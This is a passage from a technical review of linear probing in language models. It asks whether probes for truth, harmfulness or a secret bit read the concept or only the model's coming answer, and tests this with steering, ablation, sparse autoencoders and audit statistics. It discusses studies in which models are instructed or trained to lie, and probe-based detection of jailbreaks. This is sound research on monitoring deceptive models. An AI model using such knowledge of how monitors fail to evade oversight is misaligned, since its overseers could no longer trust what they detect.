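The timing is further evidence that the knowledge probe and the statement probe read different things. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the knowledge probe beat chance from the start of the model's reasoning and stayed at about the same level. The statement probe started below it, improved as the response went on, and did best in the final answer. The two other reasoning models showed the same pattern. If the knowledge probe only read the coming statement, it should have improved along with the statement probe.

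However, the knowledge probe could be detecting the researchers' edits to the problems. Adding a contradiction or removing a number changes the text, and a probe could learn to recognise such edits even if the model hasn't worked out that there is no solution. This signal, too, would be present from the beginning. Xiros and colleagues also combined responses to all prompts, including one that explained why the problem was unsolvable. They used that prompt only with unsolvable problems, so detecting it would help the knowledge probe.

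The statement probe has a different confound. Many of its training examples come from late in the response, when the model may already have written that the problem is unsolvable. Its high AUROC therefore partly reflects reading text already written rather than predicting the verdict in advance.

### Harmful requests and refused requests

Safety training teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a probe trained on typical examples can't separate harmfulness from refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested cases where the two disagree on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, three chat models released in 2023 and 2024. These cases are harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses, such as "How do I kill the lights in my room?", which sounds dangerous.

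Zhao and colleagues compared the last token of the user's request with a position a few tokens later, after the markers that the chat format puts between the request and the reply. At each layer, they separately averaged the hidden states of refused harmful requests and of accepted harmless ones, then checked which average each disagreement case was closer to.

The cases where harmfulness and refusal disagreed grouped mainly by harmfulness at the end of the request, but mainly by whether the model would refuse once the closing markers had been read. The grouping by refusal appeared in early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama-2. Reading a few tokens earlier can therefore change whether a probe tracks harmfulness or refusal.

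The separation between positions is only partial. When Zhao and colleagues removed the closing markers, the models still refused most harmful requests. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 85% in Llama-2, from 96% to 59% in Llama-3, and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2. A token cannot attend to later ones, so the hidden state at the end of the request is the same whether or not the markers follow. That state must already contain much of the information that leads to a refusal.

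Zhao and colleagues also used the hidden state at the end of the request as a detector, averaging its similarity to the harmful and harmless groups over all layers. The table shows the detector's accuracy on the disagreement cases. A detector that tracked only the model's decision to refuse would score 0% in both columns.

| Model | Harmful requests that the model accepts | Harmless requests that the model refuses |
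|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.9% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 54.6% | 91.6% |

The detector tracks harmfulness very well in Llama-2, but in the other two models it misses over 40% of the harmful requests they accept. This may be partly because the threshold is fixed at zero. A different threshold could catch more harmful requests but would raise more false alarms. Even so, these results are hard to explain if the detector reads only refusal.

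It also worked on some jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model accept harmful requests. When researchers rephrased the requests persuasively, it caught 42% to 75% of the successful jailbreaks, depending on the model. Llama Guard 3, a separate language model trained to detect unsafe text, caught at most 18%. But persuasion sometimes made the harmfulness score negative, so it may change how the model represents the request as well as whether the model refuses.

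In another test, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant replies. The models began to accept other harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed, which is encouraging for monitors that read harmfulness. Their refusal scores also hardly changed, even though the models refused less often. The refusal score therefore doesn't always match whether the model refuses, and may instead represent a tendency to refuse that the fine-tuned model later overrides.

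Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction after the closing markers, each as a difference in means. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama-2, but the different token positions could partly explain this. The strongest evidence that harmfulness and refusal differ comes from steering, in which researchers add a direction to the hidden state while the model runs.

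Adding either direction to harmless requests made Llama-3 refuse them. The harmfulness direction worked best at layer 9, where Llama-3 refused 94% of the requests, and the refusal direction worked best at layer 11, where it refused 100%. This result fits both explanations, since a model that represents a request as harmful should also refuse it.

Zhao and colleagues therefore added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to each request. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, a stronger representation of harm should now lead to "Certainly", while a stronger tendency to refuse should still lead to "No".

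In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction led to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Other models and versions of the question gave similar results.

The harmfulness direction led to a refusal in the ordinary task and to "Certainly" when the model had to judge the request. A direction that only made refusing words more likely could not do both. The refusal direction could represent either a decision to refuse or just a preference for negative words such as "No" and "Sorry", because both would have the same effect in these two tasks.

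## Does intervening on the probe's direction settle the matter?

A probe only reads the hidden state, so even a perfect score can't show whether the model uses what the probe finds. To test this, researchers change the hidden state along the probe's direction while the model runs and check whether the output changes. Zhao and colleagues used this method to separate harmfulness from refusal, but they needed two tasks that called for different replies. An intervention tested on only one kind of answer gives much weaker evidence about whether the direction represents the concept or the answer.

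### Removing, adding and swapping a direction

If w is a probe's direction, rescaled to length 1, then w · h is the amount of w in the hidden state h. Ablation removes this amount:

h′ = h − (w · h)w

Steering adds a chosen amount α, called the dose:

h′ = h + αw

The later layers then continue from h′ instead of h. For example, if h is (3, 1) and w is (1, 0), ablation gives (0, 1), and steering with α = 2 gives (5, 1).

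Researchers can also replace the amount of w in h with the amount in another example's hidden state, h₂:

h′ = h + (w · h₂ − w · h)w

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses both removal and swapping on pairs of questions that ask whether one thing causes another or the other way round. Swapping keeps the amount of w within the range that real inputs produce, while adding a large amount of it can create a hidden state that no real input would produce.

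Ablation has been a standard check on probes since Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied it in *Amnesic Probing* to BERT, an early transformer that predicts missing words. They trained a linear classifier for a grammatical property, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until a new classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label. A probe could tell with 83% accuracy whether a word ended a phrase, but removing the 22 directions involved left BERT's word-prediction accuracy at 94%. Removing 264 directions for parts of speech lowered it from 94% to 62%, while removing 264 random directions lowered it only to 90%.

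The random control matters because removing any directions can lower accuracy. To erase grammatical relations between words, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. BERT's accuracy fell to 7%, but removing as many random directions lowered it to 12%, so most of the drop had little to do with grammar. Across six properties, probe accuracy didn't correlate with the effect of removal, though with so few properties only a strong correlation would have been detectable.

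If the output doesn't change after an ablation, the ablation may have failed to remove the information. Jayabahu removed up to eight directions that carried the secret bit from a reward-trained Gemma-2-9B, and the model still answered allies truthfully at least 99.8% of the time. But new probes could still recover the bit, so the model may have kept using it.

### Four possible outcomes

At the last layer, one direction determines which of two answer tokens the model prefers. Adding enough of this direction always changes the answer, whether or not the hidden state contains the concept. We would therefore expect intervening on the probe's direction to change the answer even if that direction encodes only the answer.

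Intervening on a concept direction may leave the answer unchanged. The model may not need the concept for the task, or it may have a second copy of it in other directions. The intervention may also come too late, after the model has already used the concept.

*Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that reading a direction and steering with it is a strictly stronger test than doing either alone. That is right, but an answer direction passes both parts if the concept and the answer always agree in the test data. The reading part therefore needs disagreement cases, where the two differ:

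| Follows the concept on disagreement cases? | Changes the answer? | What this supports | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The concept is readable, and something along the direction affects the answer | The part that affects the answer may not be the concept |
| Yes | No | The concept is readable | The model may use another copy of the concept, or use it for other tasks |
| No | Yes | The direction affects the answer | The direction may contain a weaker concept component |
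| No | No | The probe doesn't reliably read the concept | Another probe may find the concept in the same hidden state |

The two-component model shows why even a probe that passes both tests may mislead. Suppose the concept and answer components are equally strong (α = β = 1) and match on 90% of the training examples (ρ = 0.8). The difference in means is then 2u + 1.6v, where u is the concept direction and v is the answer direction. If a statement is true but the model will answer "False", its score is 2 − 1.6 = +0.4, which matches the concept rather than the answer.

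Suppose the later layers determine the answer from v alone. The probe's direction, rescaled to length 1, is 0.78u + 0.62v, so steering with it still moves the answer, 62% as strongly as steering with v does. The probe passes the reading test because of its concept component and the steering test because of its answer component, even though the model never uses the concept. A probe along u alone would read the concept better, but steering with it would not affect the answer.

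### Which parts of a truth probe affect the answer?

A probe's direction can combine several components, so Tiwari and colleagues broke one down into features with a sparse autoencoder. As Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, set out, it works in two steps:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first step computes an activation fᵢ for each feature, with σ making most activations zero and the rest positive. The second step multiplies each feature direction dᵢ (a column of W_dec) by its activation and adds the products. The result, ĥ, approximates the original hidden state.

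Tiwari and colleagues took the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with the model instructed to answer incorrectly. They ranked the features first by alignment with the probe, |w · dᵢ|, and then by how much a small change in fᵢ would change the True/False logit gap. The two rankings overlap by only about 12%, but chance would give less than 1%.

Ablating a feature meant subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the hidden state. Removing shared features, which rank high on both lists, flipped far more answers than removing features that rank high only for the probe. Removing 96 shared features flipped 31% of answers, the peak, but removing 126 flipped only 10%, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way.

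These results seem to suggest that the probe mostly reads things that the model doesn't use. But a further comparison, with 16 features in each set, points to a flaw in the probe ranking:

| What the researchers removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% |
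| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features to which the logit gap is most sensitive | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

A feature's contribution to the probe's score is fᵢ(w · dᵢ), its activation multiplied by its alignment with the probe. A feature with an alignment of 0.5 and an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.05, while one with an alignment of 0.1 and an activation of 10 contributes 1. When Tiwari and colleagues took activation into account, they found, without using any information about the model's output, features that affected the answer almost as much as the probe's whole direction. The weak overlap between the two rankings is therefore poor evidence that the probe and the model rely on different information.

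This probe also tracks truth on disagreement cases. It separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, although the model answered correctly on only 40% of them, so it belongs in the first row of the outcomes table.

### Why the flips went towards "False"

Removing 16 shared features changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues explain that these features provide evidence for "True", so removing them lowers the logit gap. They think the consistent direction of the flips suggests that the features are causal.

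A simpler explanation for most of the imbalance is that the model answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements before the intervention, so there were few "False" answers to flip. If every answer had been equally likely to flip, about 80 of the 90 flips would still have gone from "True" to "False".

Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. With only two possible answers, every flip either corrects an error or creates one, and here 74 flips created errors while 16 corrected them. Almost all the new errors were on true statements that the model had labeled "True" despite the instruction to answer incorrectly. With the evidence for "True" removed, it labeled them "False", as instructed. To restore correct answers, the intervention would have needed to counteract the instruction or push true and false statements in opposite directions.

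The same counts contain better evidence that these features encode truth. The accuracy implies that the model had called at most 322 true statements and at least 388 false ones "True". Removing the features flipped its answer on at least 70 of those true statements but at most 16 of those false ones. A uniform push towards "False" should have affected both groups, unless the model was already less sure of its answer on the true statements, which is possible because the instruction called for "False" there.

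The method also depends on how well the autoencoder preserves the probe's signal. When Tiwari and colleagues tried it on a probe for cheating in code, the autoencoder's reconstruction of the hidden state retained only 26% of the probe's margin. Removing features hardly changed the probe's predictions on the original hidden states, so the method couldn't show what that probe was reading.

### A better probe with less effect on the answer

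Jayabahu compared two directions in the secret-bit game, using a Gemma-2-9B instructed to lie to rivals. One came from the mixed probe, which reads the bit correctly on rival trials. The other came from the ally-trained probe, which ranks those trials in reverse in late layers.

Jayabahu added each direction at layer 32 of 42, with ten doses from −1.37 to +1.37 times the typical length of the hidden state. Without steering, the model answered truthfully on 41.9% of rival trials where the bit was 1. This rate ranged only from 36.5% to 52.4% with the mixed direction, but from 16.1% to 92.9% with the ally-trained direction. The direction from the probe that read the bit better had much less influence on the answer, which also happens in the two-component model when the later layers use only the answer component.

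This doesn't prove that the ally-trained direction is an answer direction, because a direction that represents the bit could produce the same results. In each condition, Jayabahu added the same dose to every trial. If the direction represents a tendency to answer "1", a positive dose makes that answer more likely, which raises the truthful rate when the bit is 1 and lowers it when the bit is 0. If it represents "the bit is 1" and the model uses this to answer honestly, a positive dose also makes "1" more likely on every trial, so the truthful rate changes in the same way.

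The main experiment could not show a fall in the truthful rate when the bit was 0, because the model always lied on those trials without steering. Jayabahu therefore repeated the test with models that had to infer the bit and sometimes answered truthfully whichever value it had. Both explanations also predict the result in Qwen2.5-14B, where moving from a negative to a positive dose of the ally-trained direction raised the truthful rate from 52.6% to 68.9% when the bit was 1 and lowered it from 18.6% to 11.4% when the bit was 0.

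Matching the sign of the dose to the true bit on each trial wouldn't solve the problem. It would push every answer towards the truth, and an answer direction could do that just as well as a truth direction.

The difference between the two directions also depended on the layer. At layers 8 and 16, they were nearly identical and had similar effects. At layer 24, steering strongly along either one completely controlled the answer. At layer 40, neither had much effect, even though the ally-trained probe follows the answer near the output. A direction can predict an answer without influencing it, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues also found when they steered Qwen3-4B along a direction that predicted its preference.

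### Why steering tests favour answer directions

Researchers often measure steering by how much more likely a particular output token becomes. Billa used this measure for 24 pairs of answer classes, such as which continent a place is in. For each pair, Billa took the average hidden state of prompts with a target answer and subtracted the average for prompts with other answers. Adding the resulting direction to the hidden states of the other prompts should make the target token more likely.

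The best predictor of steering success was logit-lens accuracy, the share of prompts for which the lens ranks the correct token first. In five models, the correlation between its peak over all layers and the strongest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. The continent direction, for example, had a peak accuracy of 70% and raised the target token's probability by 0.77 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Part of this correlation comes from concepts that the logit lens never detects and steering never affects. Among concepts with a peak accuracy above 10%, the correlation was only 0.50 to 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, but it stayed at 0.84 or higher in the other three models.

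Billa explains the correlation with an approximation. If C is the final normalisation followed by the unembedding, then

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

Adding a direction d therefore raises the target token's logit if C(d) gives that token a high score. The approximation skips the layers between the intervention and the output, so it works best for directions that already align with the output. Although logistic regression could classify the prompts at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, steering in the early layers had no effect on the target token.

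In these tasks, the concept is the answer. A prompt belongs to the class "Asia" because its correct continuation is "Asia". The correlation shows that directions aligned with an output token can produce that token, but early directions may still carry a usable concept that later layers have to transform before it affects the output. Billa also found that a refusal direction worked at the middle layer of a small Llama model, whereas in Gemma the five core factual groups had not yet appeared in the logit lens by the middle layer.

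The layers where a probe is accurate aren't necessarily those where intervening on its direction has the most effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe was informative in layers 0 to 15 of Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images. Intervening along the same direction had its largest effect at layer 5, which didn't stand out in the probe's accuracy.

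### Features that detect and features that produce

Arad and colleagues found a similar split among sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They applied the logit lens to each feature's direction to find the 20 tokens the feature promotes most. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list. To get its output score, they amplified the feature during a neutral prompt and measured how much more likely the best-ranked token on the list became.

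Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero, while the last third showed the opposite pattern. For example, a feature at layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A feature at layer 22 that promotes "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair.

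A probe could use either kind of feature. An input feature may be ideal for recognising that a text is about a concept, even though amplifying it doesn't make the model write about the concept.

Selecting features by their output scores improved steering. On the steering benchmark AxBench, the strictest cut-off raised the benchmark score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues claim a two- to threefold improvement, but this is relative to the lower scores that the benchmark's creators had reported.

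Another test measured success by counting the same 20 tokens in the generated text, so the output score and the outcome measure much the same thing. A feature for harmful requests could make a model refuse without making harm-related words more likely, and it would then get a low output score. Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures, but concept probes often work well there. Selecting by output score would discard such features, even if later layers depend on them.

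### The best direction for reading is rarely the best for steering

Comparing different probes by their effect on the answer has another problem, because some directions disturb the model more than others. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, controlled for this by comparing directions at the same side effect, which they measured as the average change in next-token probabilities on unrelated sentences. Their directions form a continuous range:

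w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Σ is the within-group covariance matrix and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the LDA direction. As λ grows, the correction for spread weakens and the direction approaches the difference in means.

In tests on truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, the best probes corrected substantially for spread and reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference in means. This difference between the best directions for probing and for steering appeared in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, with ten layers tested in each model.

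For truthfulness, the researchers measured how much steering increased the model's preference for a true answer over the best false one. The best probe direction had only 21% to 64% as much effect as the difference in means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, and a direction between the two did 27% to 56% better. But this gain shrank in Qwen and disappeared in the other two models when they used matching texts for probing and steering.

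A direction can be good for reading a concept but worse for steering the model. Suppose the first entry of a hidden state is the concept plus noise, and the second is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second entry from the first recovers the concept exactly, so the best probe has weights (1, −1). The difference in means between examples with and without the concept is along (1, 0), because the noise averages to zero in both groups.

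If the model uses only the first entry, a steering step of length 1 along the difference in means changes that entry by 1. The same step along the probe's direction changes it by 0.71, because the step also changes the noise entry. The better probe therefore steers less here, although neither direction is related to the answer. Weak steering alone doesn't show that a probe reads something the model doesn't use.

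In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown" and counted how often they replied "I don't know". The positive training examples were questions for which none of the model's six replies was correct, but in 68% to 92% of these, depending on the model, it had abstained rather than given a wrong answer. Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge that the difference in means mainly separates questions on which the model will abstain from questions it will answer correctly.

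Steering towards "unknown" raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model's wrong answers varied, and by 2 to 5 points where it kept repeating the same wrong answer. Abstention alone can't show whether the direction represents not knowing or saying "I don't know", because a direction for saying "I don't know" would also change an uncertain answer more easily than a confident one.

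### One intervention, several behaviours

A more informative test changes the supposed concept and checks behaviours that depend on it in different ways. The secret-bit game suits this test because the same bit requires opposite answers to an ally and a rival. Suppose researchers push the hidden state along a direction thought to mean "the bit is 1", before the model applies its rule for rivals. The table shows which answer should become more likely, depending on what the direction represents. In the last column, the model replies to an ally in a code where K means 1.

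| What the direction represents | Ally asks | Rival asks | Ally asks, letter code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secret bit | "1" | "0" | "K" |
| The answer's meaning | "1" | "1" | "K" |
| The output token "1" | "1" | "1" | No clear change |

If the direction represents the bit, the same intervention should make the model answer "1" to allies and "0" to rivals. A general tendency to answer "1" can't produce these opposite changes. The letter code then separates the meaning of the answer from the token that expresses it.

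Jayabahu steered only rival trials, where pushing the ally-trained direction towards 1 made "1" more common. This is evidence against the direction representing the bit before the model applies its rule for rivals, since steering such a direction should have made "0" more common. It doesn't rule out a later truth feature that competes with the instruction to lie. Layer 32 may be too late for this test, because the model may already have computed its answer by then. Repeating the experiment at several earlier layers, with both allies and rivals, would be more informative.

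The harmfulness experiment by Zhao and colleagues has this structure, since intervening on the same direction led to a refusal in one task and to "Certainly" in the other. For a truth probe, researchers could push the representation of a false statement towards "true" under an honest instruction and under an instruction to lie. If the model uses the truth direction in both cases, the push should make "True" more likely under the honest instruction and "False" more likely under the instruction to lie. If the push changes neither answer, the probe may still read truth correctly, but the model may be using another copy of that information.

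## Which tests show what a given probe reads?

Intervening on the model takes more work than scoring a probe on new data, and the results are hard to interpret without examples where the concept and the answer differ. A researcher can therefore start with tests that need only the probe's scores and intervene later.

### A working order

For every trial, the researcher first records everything that could produce the probe's score: the concept label, the prescribed answer, the emitted answer, the output token, the instruction and simple features of the text, such as its length. The emitted answer has to come from the model's actual replies, because some models ignore the instruction. Labels that agree on every training example are aliased, so later tests have to separate them.

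The table lists the tests that follow, in order. "Concept AUROC" means the AUROC for the concept label on disagreement cases.

| Test | Counts for the concept | Counts for the answer | Counts for neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build disagreement cases | Concept AUROC well above 0.5 | Concept AUROC well below 0.5 | Concept AUROC near 0.5 |
| Randomise the answer words | Concept AUROC stays high | Concept AUROC stays low (the answer's meaning), or the score follows one word (the output token) | Scores change only on agreeing cases |
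| Hold out templates | Concept AUROC stays high in new wordings | Concept AUROC stays low in new wordings | Concept AUROC goes to 0.5 in new wordings |
| Score one frozen probe beside refitted ones | The frozen probe follows the concept in every condition | The frozen probe follows the answer in every condition | Only the refitted scores change |
| Plot every layer | Concept AUROC stays high after the answer becomes readable | Concept AUROC drops below 0.5 once the answer becomes readable | No layer beats a classifier that sees only the text |

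A concept AUROC near 0.5 can also mean that the probe reads both the concept and the answer and the two cancel, as they do in the two-component model when they are equally strong.

Randomizing the answer words helps only if the model uses them evenly. Jayabahu checked this in the secret-bit game, where one reward-trained Gemma model chose the alphabetically earlier letter on 48% of ally trials and 54% of rival trials. If the model had always preferred one letter, the output token could again have explained the probe's result.

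A random split doesn't test whether a probe transfers to new templates, because it leaves near-copies of the training prompts in the test set. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict what a user's request requires, such as a live lookup or a calculation. They generated many of the requests in families of eight that share a scenario, kept each family in a single split, and reserved five of 25 subject areas for testing. But poor transfer to a new template is hard to interpret, because probes for the answer can also transfer poorly, as they did in Qwen3-4B.

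If the scores of refitted probes change between conditions but those of a frozen probe don't, the change comes from the refitted probes' weights, as it did when Jayabahu varied the instruction to lie. A frozen probe's scores also depend on the condition it was trained in, so it's worth freezing probes from several conditions.

Plotting results at every layer protects against choosing the layer that happens to support the preferred reading. The curves can also change direction. In one of Jayabahu's Llama models, the ally-trained probe's AUROC was 0.000 at layers 18 to 21 and rose slightly, to 0.056, by layer 32. A researcher who needs a single layer can choose it on validation data and test it on fresh examples.

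Every score from these tests should also have a confidence interval. With 75 positive and 75 negative trials, a probe with no predictive power gets an AUROC between about 0.41 and 0.59 in 95% of samples. With 25 of each, the range is about 0.34 to 0.66. Jayabahu notes that even an AUROC of 1.000 leaves uncertainty about new examples. Jayabahu couldn't give intervals for the main comparisons because the records lacked the exact number of trials of each kind.

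Examples that share a template aren't independent, so confidence intervals should account for this. Choo and colleagues resampled their test set 10,000 times with replacement, drawing whole scenario families where these existed and single requests otherwise. Their probes on Llama-3.1-8B got 94.0% of requests right, with an interval of 92.5% to 95.4%.

### An audit with four kinds of trial

Suppose a developer has trained a "truth" probe at every layer on questions that a model answers correctly. An auditor collects 400 new trials, 100 for each combination of concept label and emitted answer, and averages the probe's scores at a middle and a late layer:

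| Statement | Model's answer | Mean score, middle layer | Mean score, late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | "True" | 2.0 | 6 |
| true | "False" | 1.6 | −4 |
| false | "True" | −1.6 | 4 |
| false | "False" | −2.0 | −6 |

The developer has seen only the first and last rows, where the margin grows from 2 − (−2) = 4 to 6 − (−6) = 12, so the late layer looks three times as good. The two middle rows show that the late probe gives true statements a negative score whenever the model calls them false.

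To put a number on this, let s₁₀ be the mean score for a true statement that the model calls "False", and name the other three means in the same way. The concept effect is the average change in score between false and true statements with the answer held fixed:

concept effect = ½[(s₁₁ − s₀₁) + (s₁₀ − s₀₀)]

The answer effect holds the statement's truth fixed and changes the answer:

answer effect = ½[(s₁₁ − s₁₀) + (s₀₁ − s₀₀)]

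At the middle layer, the concept effect is ½[3.6 + 3.6] = 3.6 and the answer effect is ½[0.4 + 0.4] = 0.4. At the late layer, the concept effect is ½[2 + 2] = 2 and the answer effect is ½[10 + 10] = 10. The AUROCs in the next table are based on an assumed standard deviation of 2 for scores within each group.

| | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on agreeing cases | 4 | 12 |
| Concept effect | 3.6 | 2 |
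| Answer effect | 0.4 | 10 |
| Concept AUROC on agreeing cases | 0.92 | above 0.999 |
| Concept AUROC on disagreement cases | 0.87 | 0.002 |

When the concept and the answer agree, the probe's margin is the sum of their effects, so it doesn't show how large each one is. When they disagree, the margin is the concept effect minus the answer effect, which is 3.2 at the middle layer and −8 at the late one. Between those layers, the margin on agreeing cases grows from 4 to 12 because the answer effect rises from 0.4 to 10, while the concept effect falls from 3.6 to 2.

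A regression gives the same effects along with their standard errors:

score = b₀ + b_C·C + b_A·A + b_CA·C·A + error

C is +½ for a true statement and −½ for a false one, and A is +½ for the answer "True" and −½ for "False". With this coding, b_C is the concept effect and b_A is the answer effect. The last coefficient, b_CA, measures how much the effect of one label depends on the other, and is zero at both layers here. Lu used the same two averages to separate correctness from self-judgement, but took them over hidden states rather than scores. If the data contain no disagreement cases, C and A are the same column of numbers, and the regression has no unique solution.

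With a standard deviation of 2 and 100 trials per group, each effect has a standard error of 0.2. The answer effect at the middle layer is 0.4, or two standard errors, which is barely distinguishable from zero. If the auditor had instead taken 400 ordinary trials from a model that answers 95% of them correctly, the groups might have had 190, 10, 10 and 190 trials. The standard error would then be 0.46, more than twice as large, because it depends mostly on the two small groups.

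### What the regression can get wrong

Because the developer refitted the probe at each layer, the concept effect can fall from 3.6 to 2 even while the concept component grows, so the fall doesn't show that the model's representation of truth weakened. Suppose the hidden states follow the two-component model, and each probe is a difference in means rescaled to length 1. The effects then correspond to a concept component that grows from 1.90 at the middle layer to 2.45 at the late one, and an answer component that grows from 0.63 to 5.48. In this case, the concept effect falls only because the new probe gives most of its weight to the answer.

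If the two directions stay the same between the layers, the middle-layer probe applied unchanged to the late layer would have a concept effect of 4.6 and an answer effect of 3.5. It would still give a positive average score, about 0.6, to true statements that the model calls "False". The auditor should therefore run the regression on both frozen and refitted probes, and train a late probe on all four groups before concluding that the truth is no longer readable.

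Like raw margins, both effects grow with the length of the hidden states, but their ratio doesn't, so comparing layers by the ratio is safer than comparing them by either effect alone. The ratio of concept effect to answer effect is 9 to 1 at the middle layer and 1 to 5 at the late one.

The four groups can differ in other ways too. If every disagreement case comes from an instruction to lie, the word "lie" may shift both disagreement groups up or down together, which changes b_CA but not the other two effects.

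Disagreement cases that are the model's own mistakes pose a harder problem, because the model may represent truth less clearly on questions it gets wrong. If the score had no answer component but was ±2.0 on questions the model answers correctly and ±1.6 on the others, the means would be the same as those of the middle layer, and the regression would still give an answer effect of 0.4. A weaker representation of truth can't explain the late layer, where the scores change sign.

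### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The audit compares the concept with the answer, but the probe may be reading neither. It may have memorised its training data or rely on the wording of the examples. Researchers have used shuffled and random labels to check for memorisation since before transformers were common in probing work.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an earlier, recurrent language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag in every sentence, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn this only by memorising a tag for each word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

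| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network can memorise nearly everything, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also memorised a good deal. ELMo's layers rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% and 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first).

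Later work questioned what control tasks measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that giving each word a fixed random tag makes the task fairly trivial and unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran a control task on a model with random weights, and accuracy dropped substantially. Accuracy should have stayed the same if only the probe's capacity mattered. The control score therefore also depends on how easily a probe can identify words in the hidden states.

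Shuffling the training labels is a weaker test. Abdelwahab and colleagues did this with their concept probes, and accuracy on the original test set fell to about 50% at every layer. But any probe trained on meaningless labels should score about 50% on balanced test data, however well it memorises. Their probes passed this test even though an average of unprocessed word vectors was enough for 87% accuracy, so passing doesn't rule out that a probe is reading the text's wording.

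Shuffling labels is more useful for finding out how much of a score comes from the researcher's choices. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports each direction's best AUROC over all layers and ignores its sign. A meaningless direction that scores 0.42 at some layer therefore counts as 0.58, and its best score over many layers will be higher still, so the baseline is above 0.5. To estimate it, the researchers permuted only the labels used to build the direction and kept the prompts, method and choice of layer the same. Only three of the 11 combinations of model and concept, which covered refusal and awareness of being evaluated, scored more than two standard deviations above this baseline.

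Ignoring the sign also makes it harder to tell whether a probe reads the concept or the answer. A direction that ranks disagreement cases almost perfectly in reverse would look like a success, even though that reversal is the main evidence that a probe reads the answer.

None of these controls separates the concept from the answer. The hidden state contains information about both, so a probe that reads the model's eventual answer would also pass them all.

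### Classifiers that see only the text

To test whether a probe is only picking up wording, researchers train a classifier on the text alone, usually on word counts, and compare it with the probe. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about the model's internal information only to the extent that it beats both the best text classifier and always guessing the most common label, and reports the difference in percentage points.

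That difference varies a lot between concepts. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts alone reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaks, which tend to contain distinctive words. For sentiment, the method based on hidden states scored 13 points higher than word counts. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), word counts from Gemma-3-12B's responses predicted sycophancy with AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.97 on two datasets, within 0.03 of the probe. For Llama-3.1-8B, word counts reached 0.84 and 0.88, and the probe scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher.

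Comparing a probe with a word-count classifier is fair only if both get the same training labels. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the word-count score for toxicity was 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000, so a researcher could make a probe look better by training the baseline on less data. The baseline can also have the unfair advantage. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, a word-count classifier separated the test items with an AUROC of 0.993, but it was trained on the same kind of label as the test items, and the probe direction wasn't. The paper therefore claims only that a high score on these items is weak evidence, not that text beats the probe.

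If a probe and a word-count classifier predict toxicity equally well, the result doesn't show whether the probe is detecting slurs or the model represents toxicity and slurs happen to predict it well. If the probe does better, the hidden states contain information that word counts miss, but that information could be the model's eventual answer.

### Misleading wording

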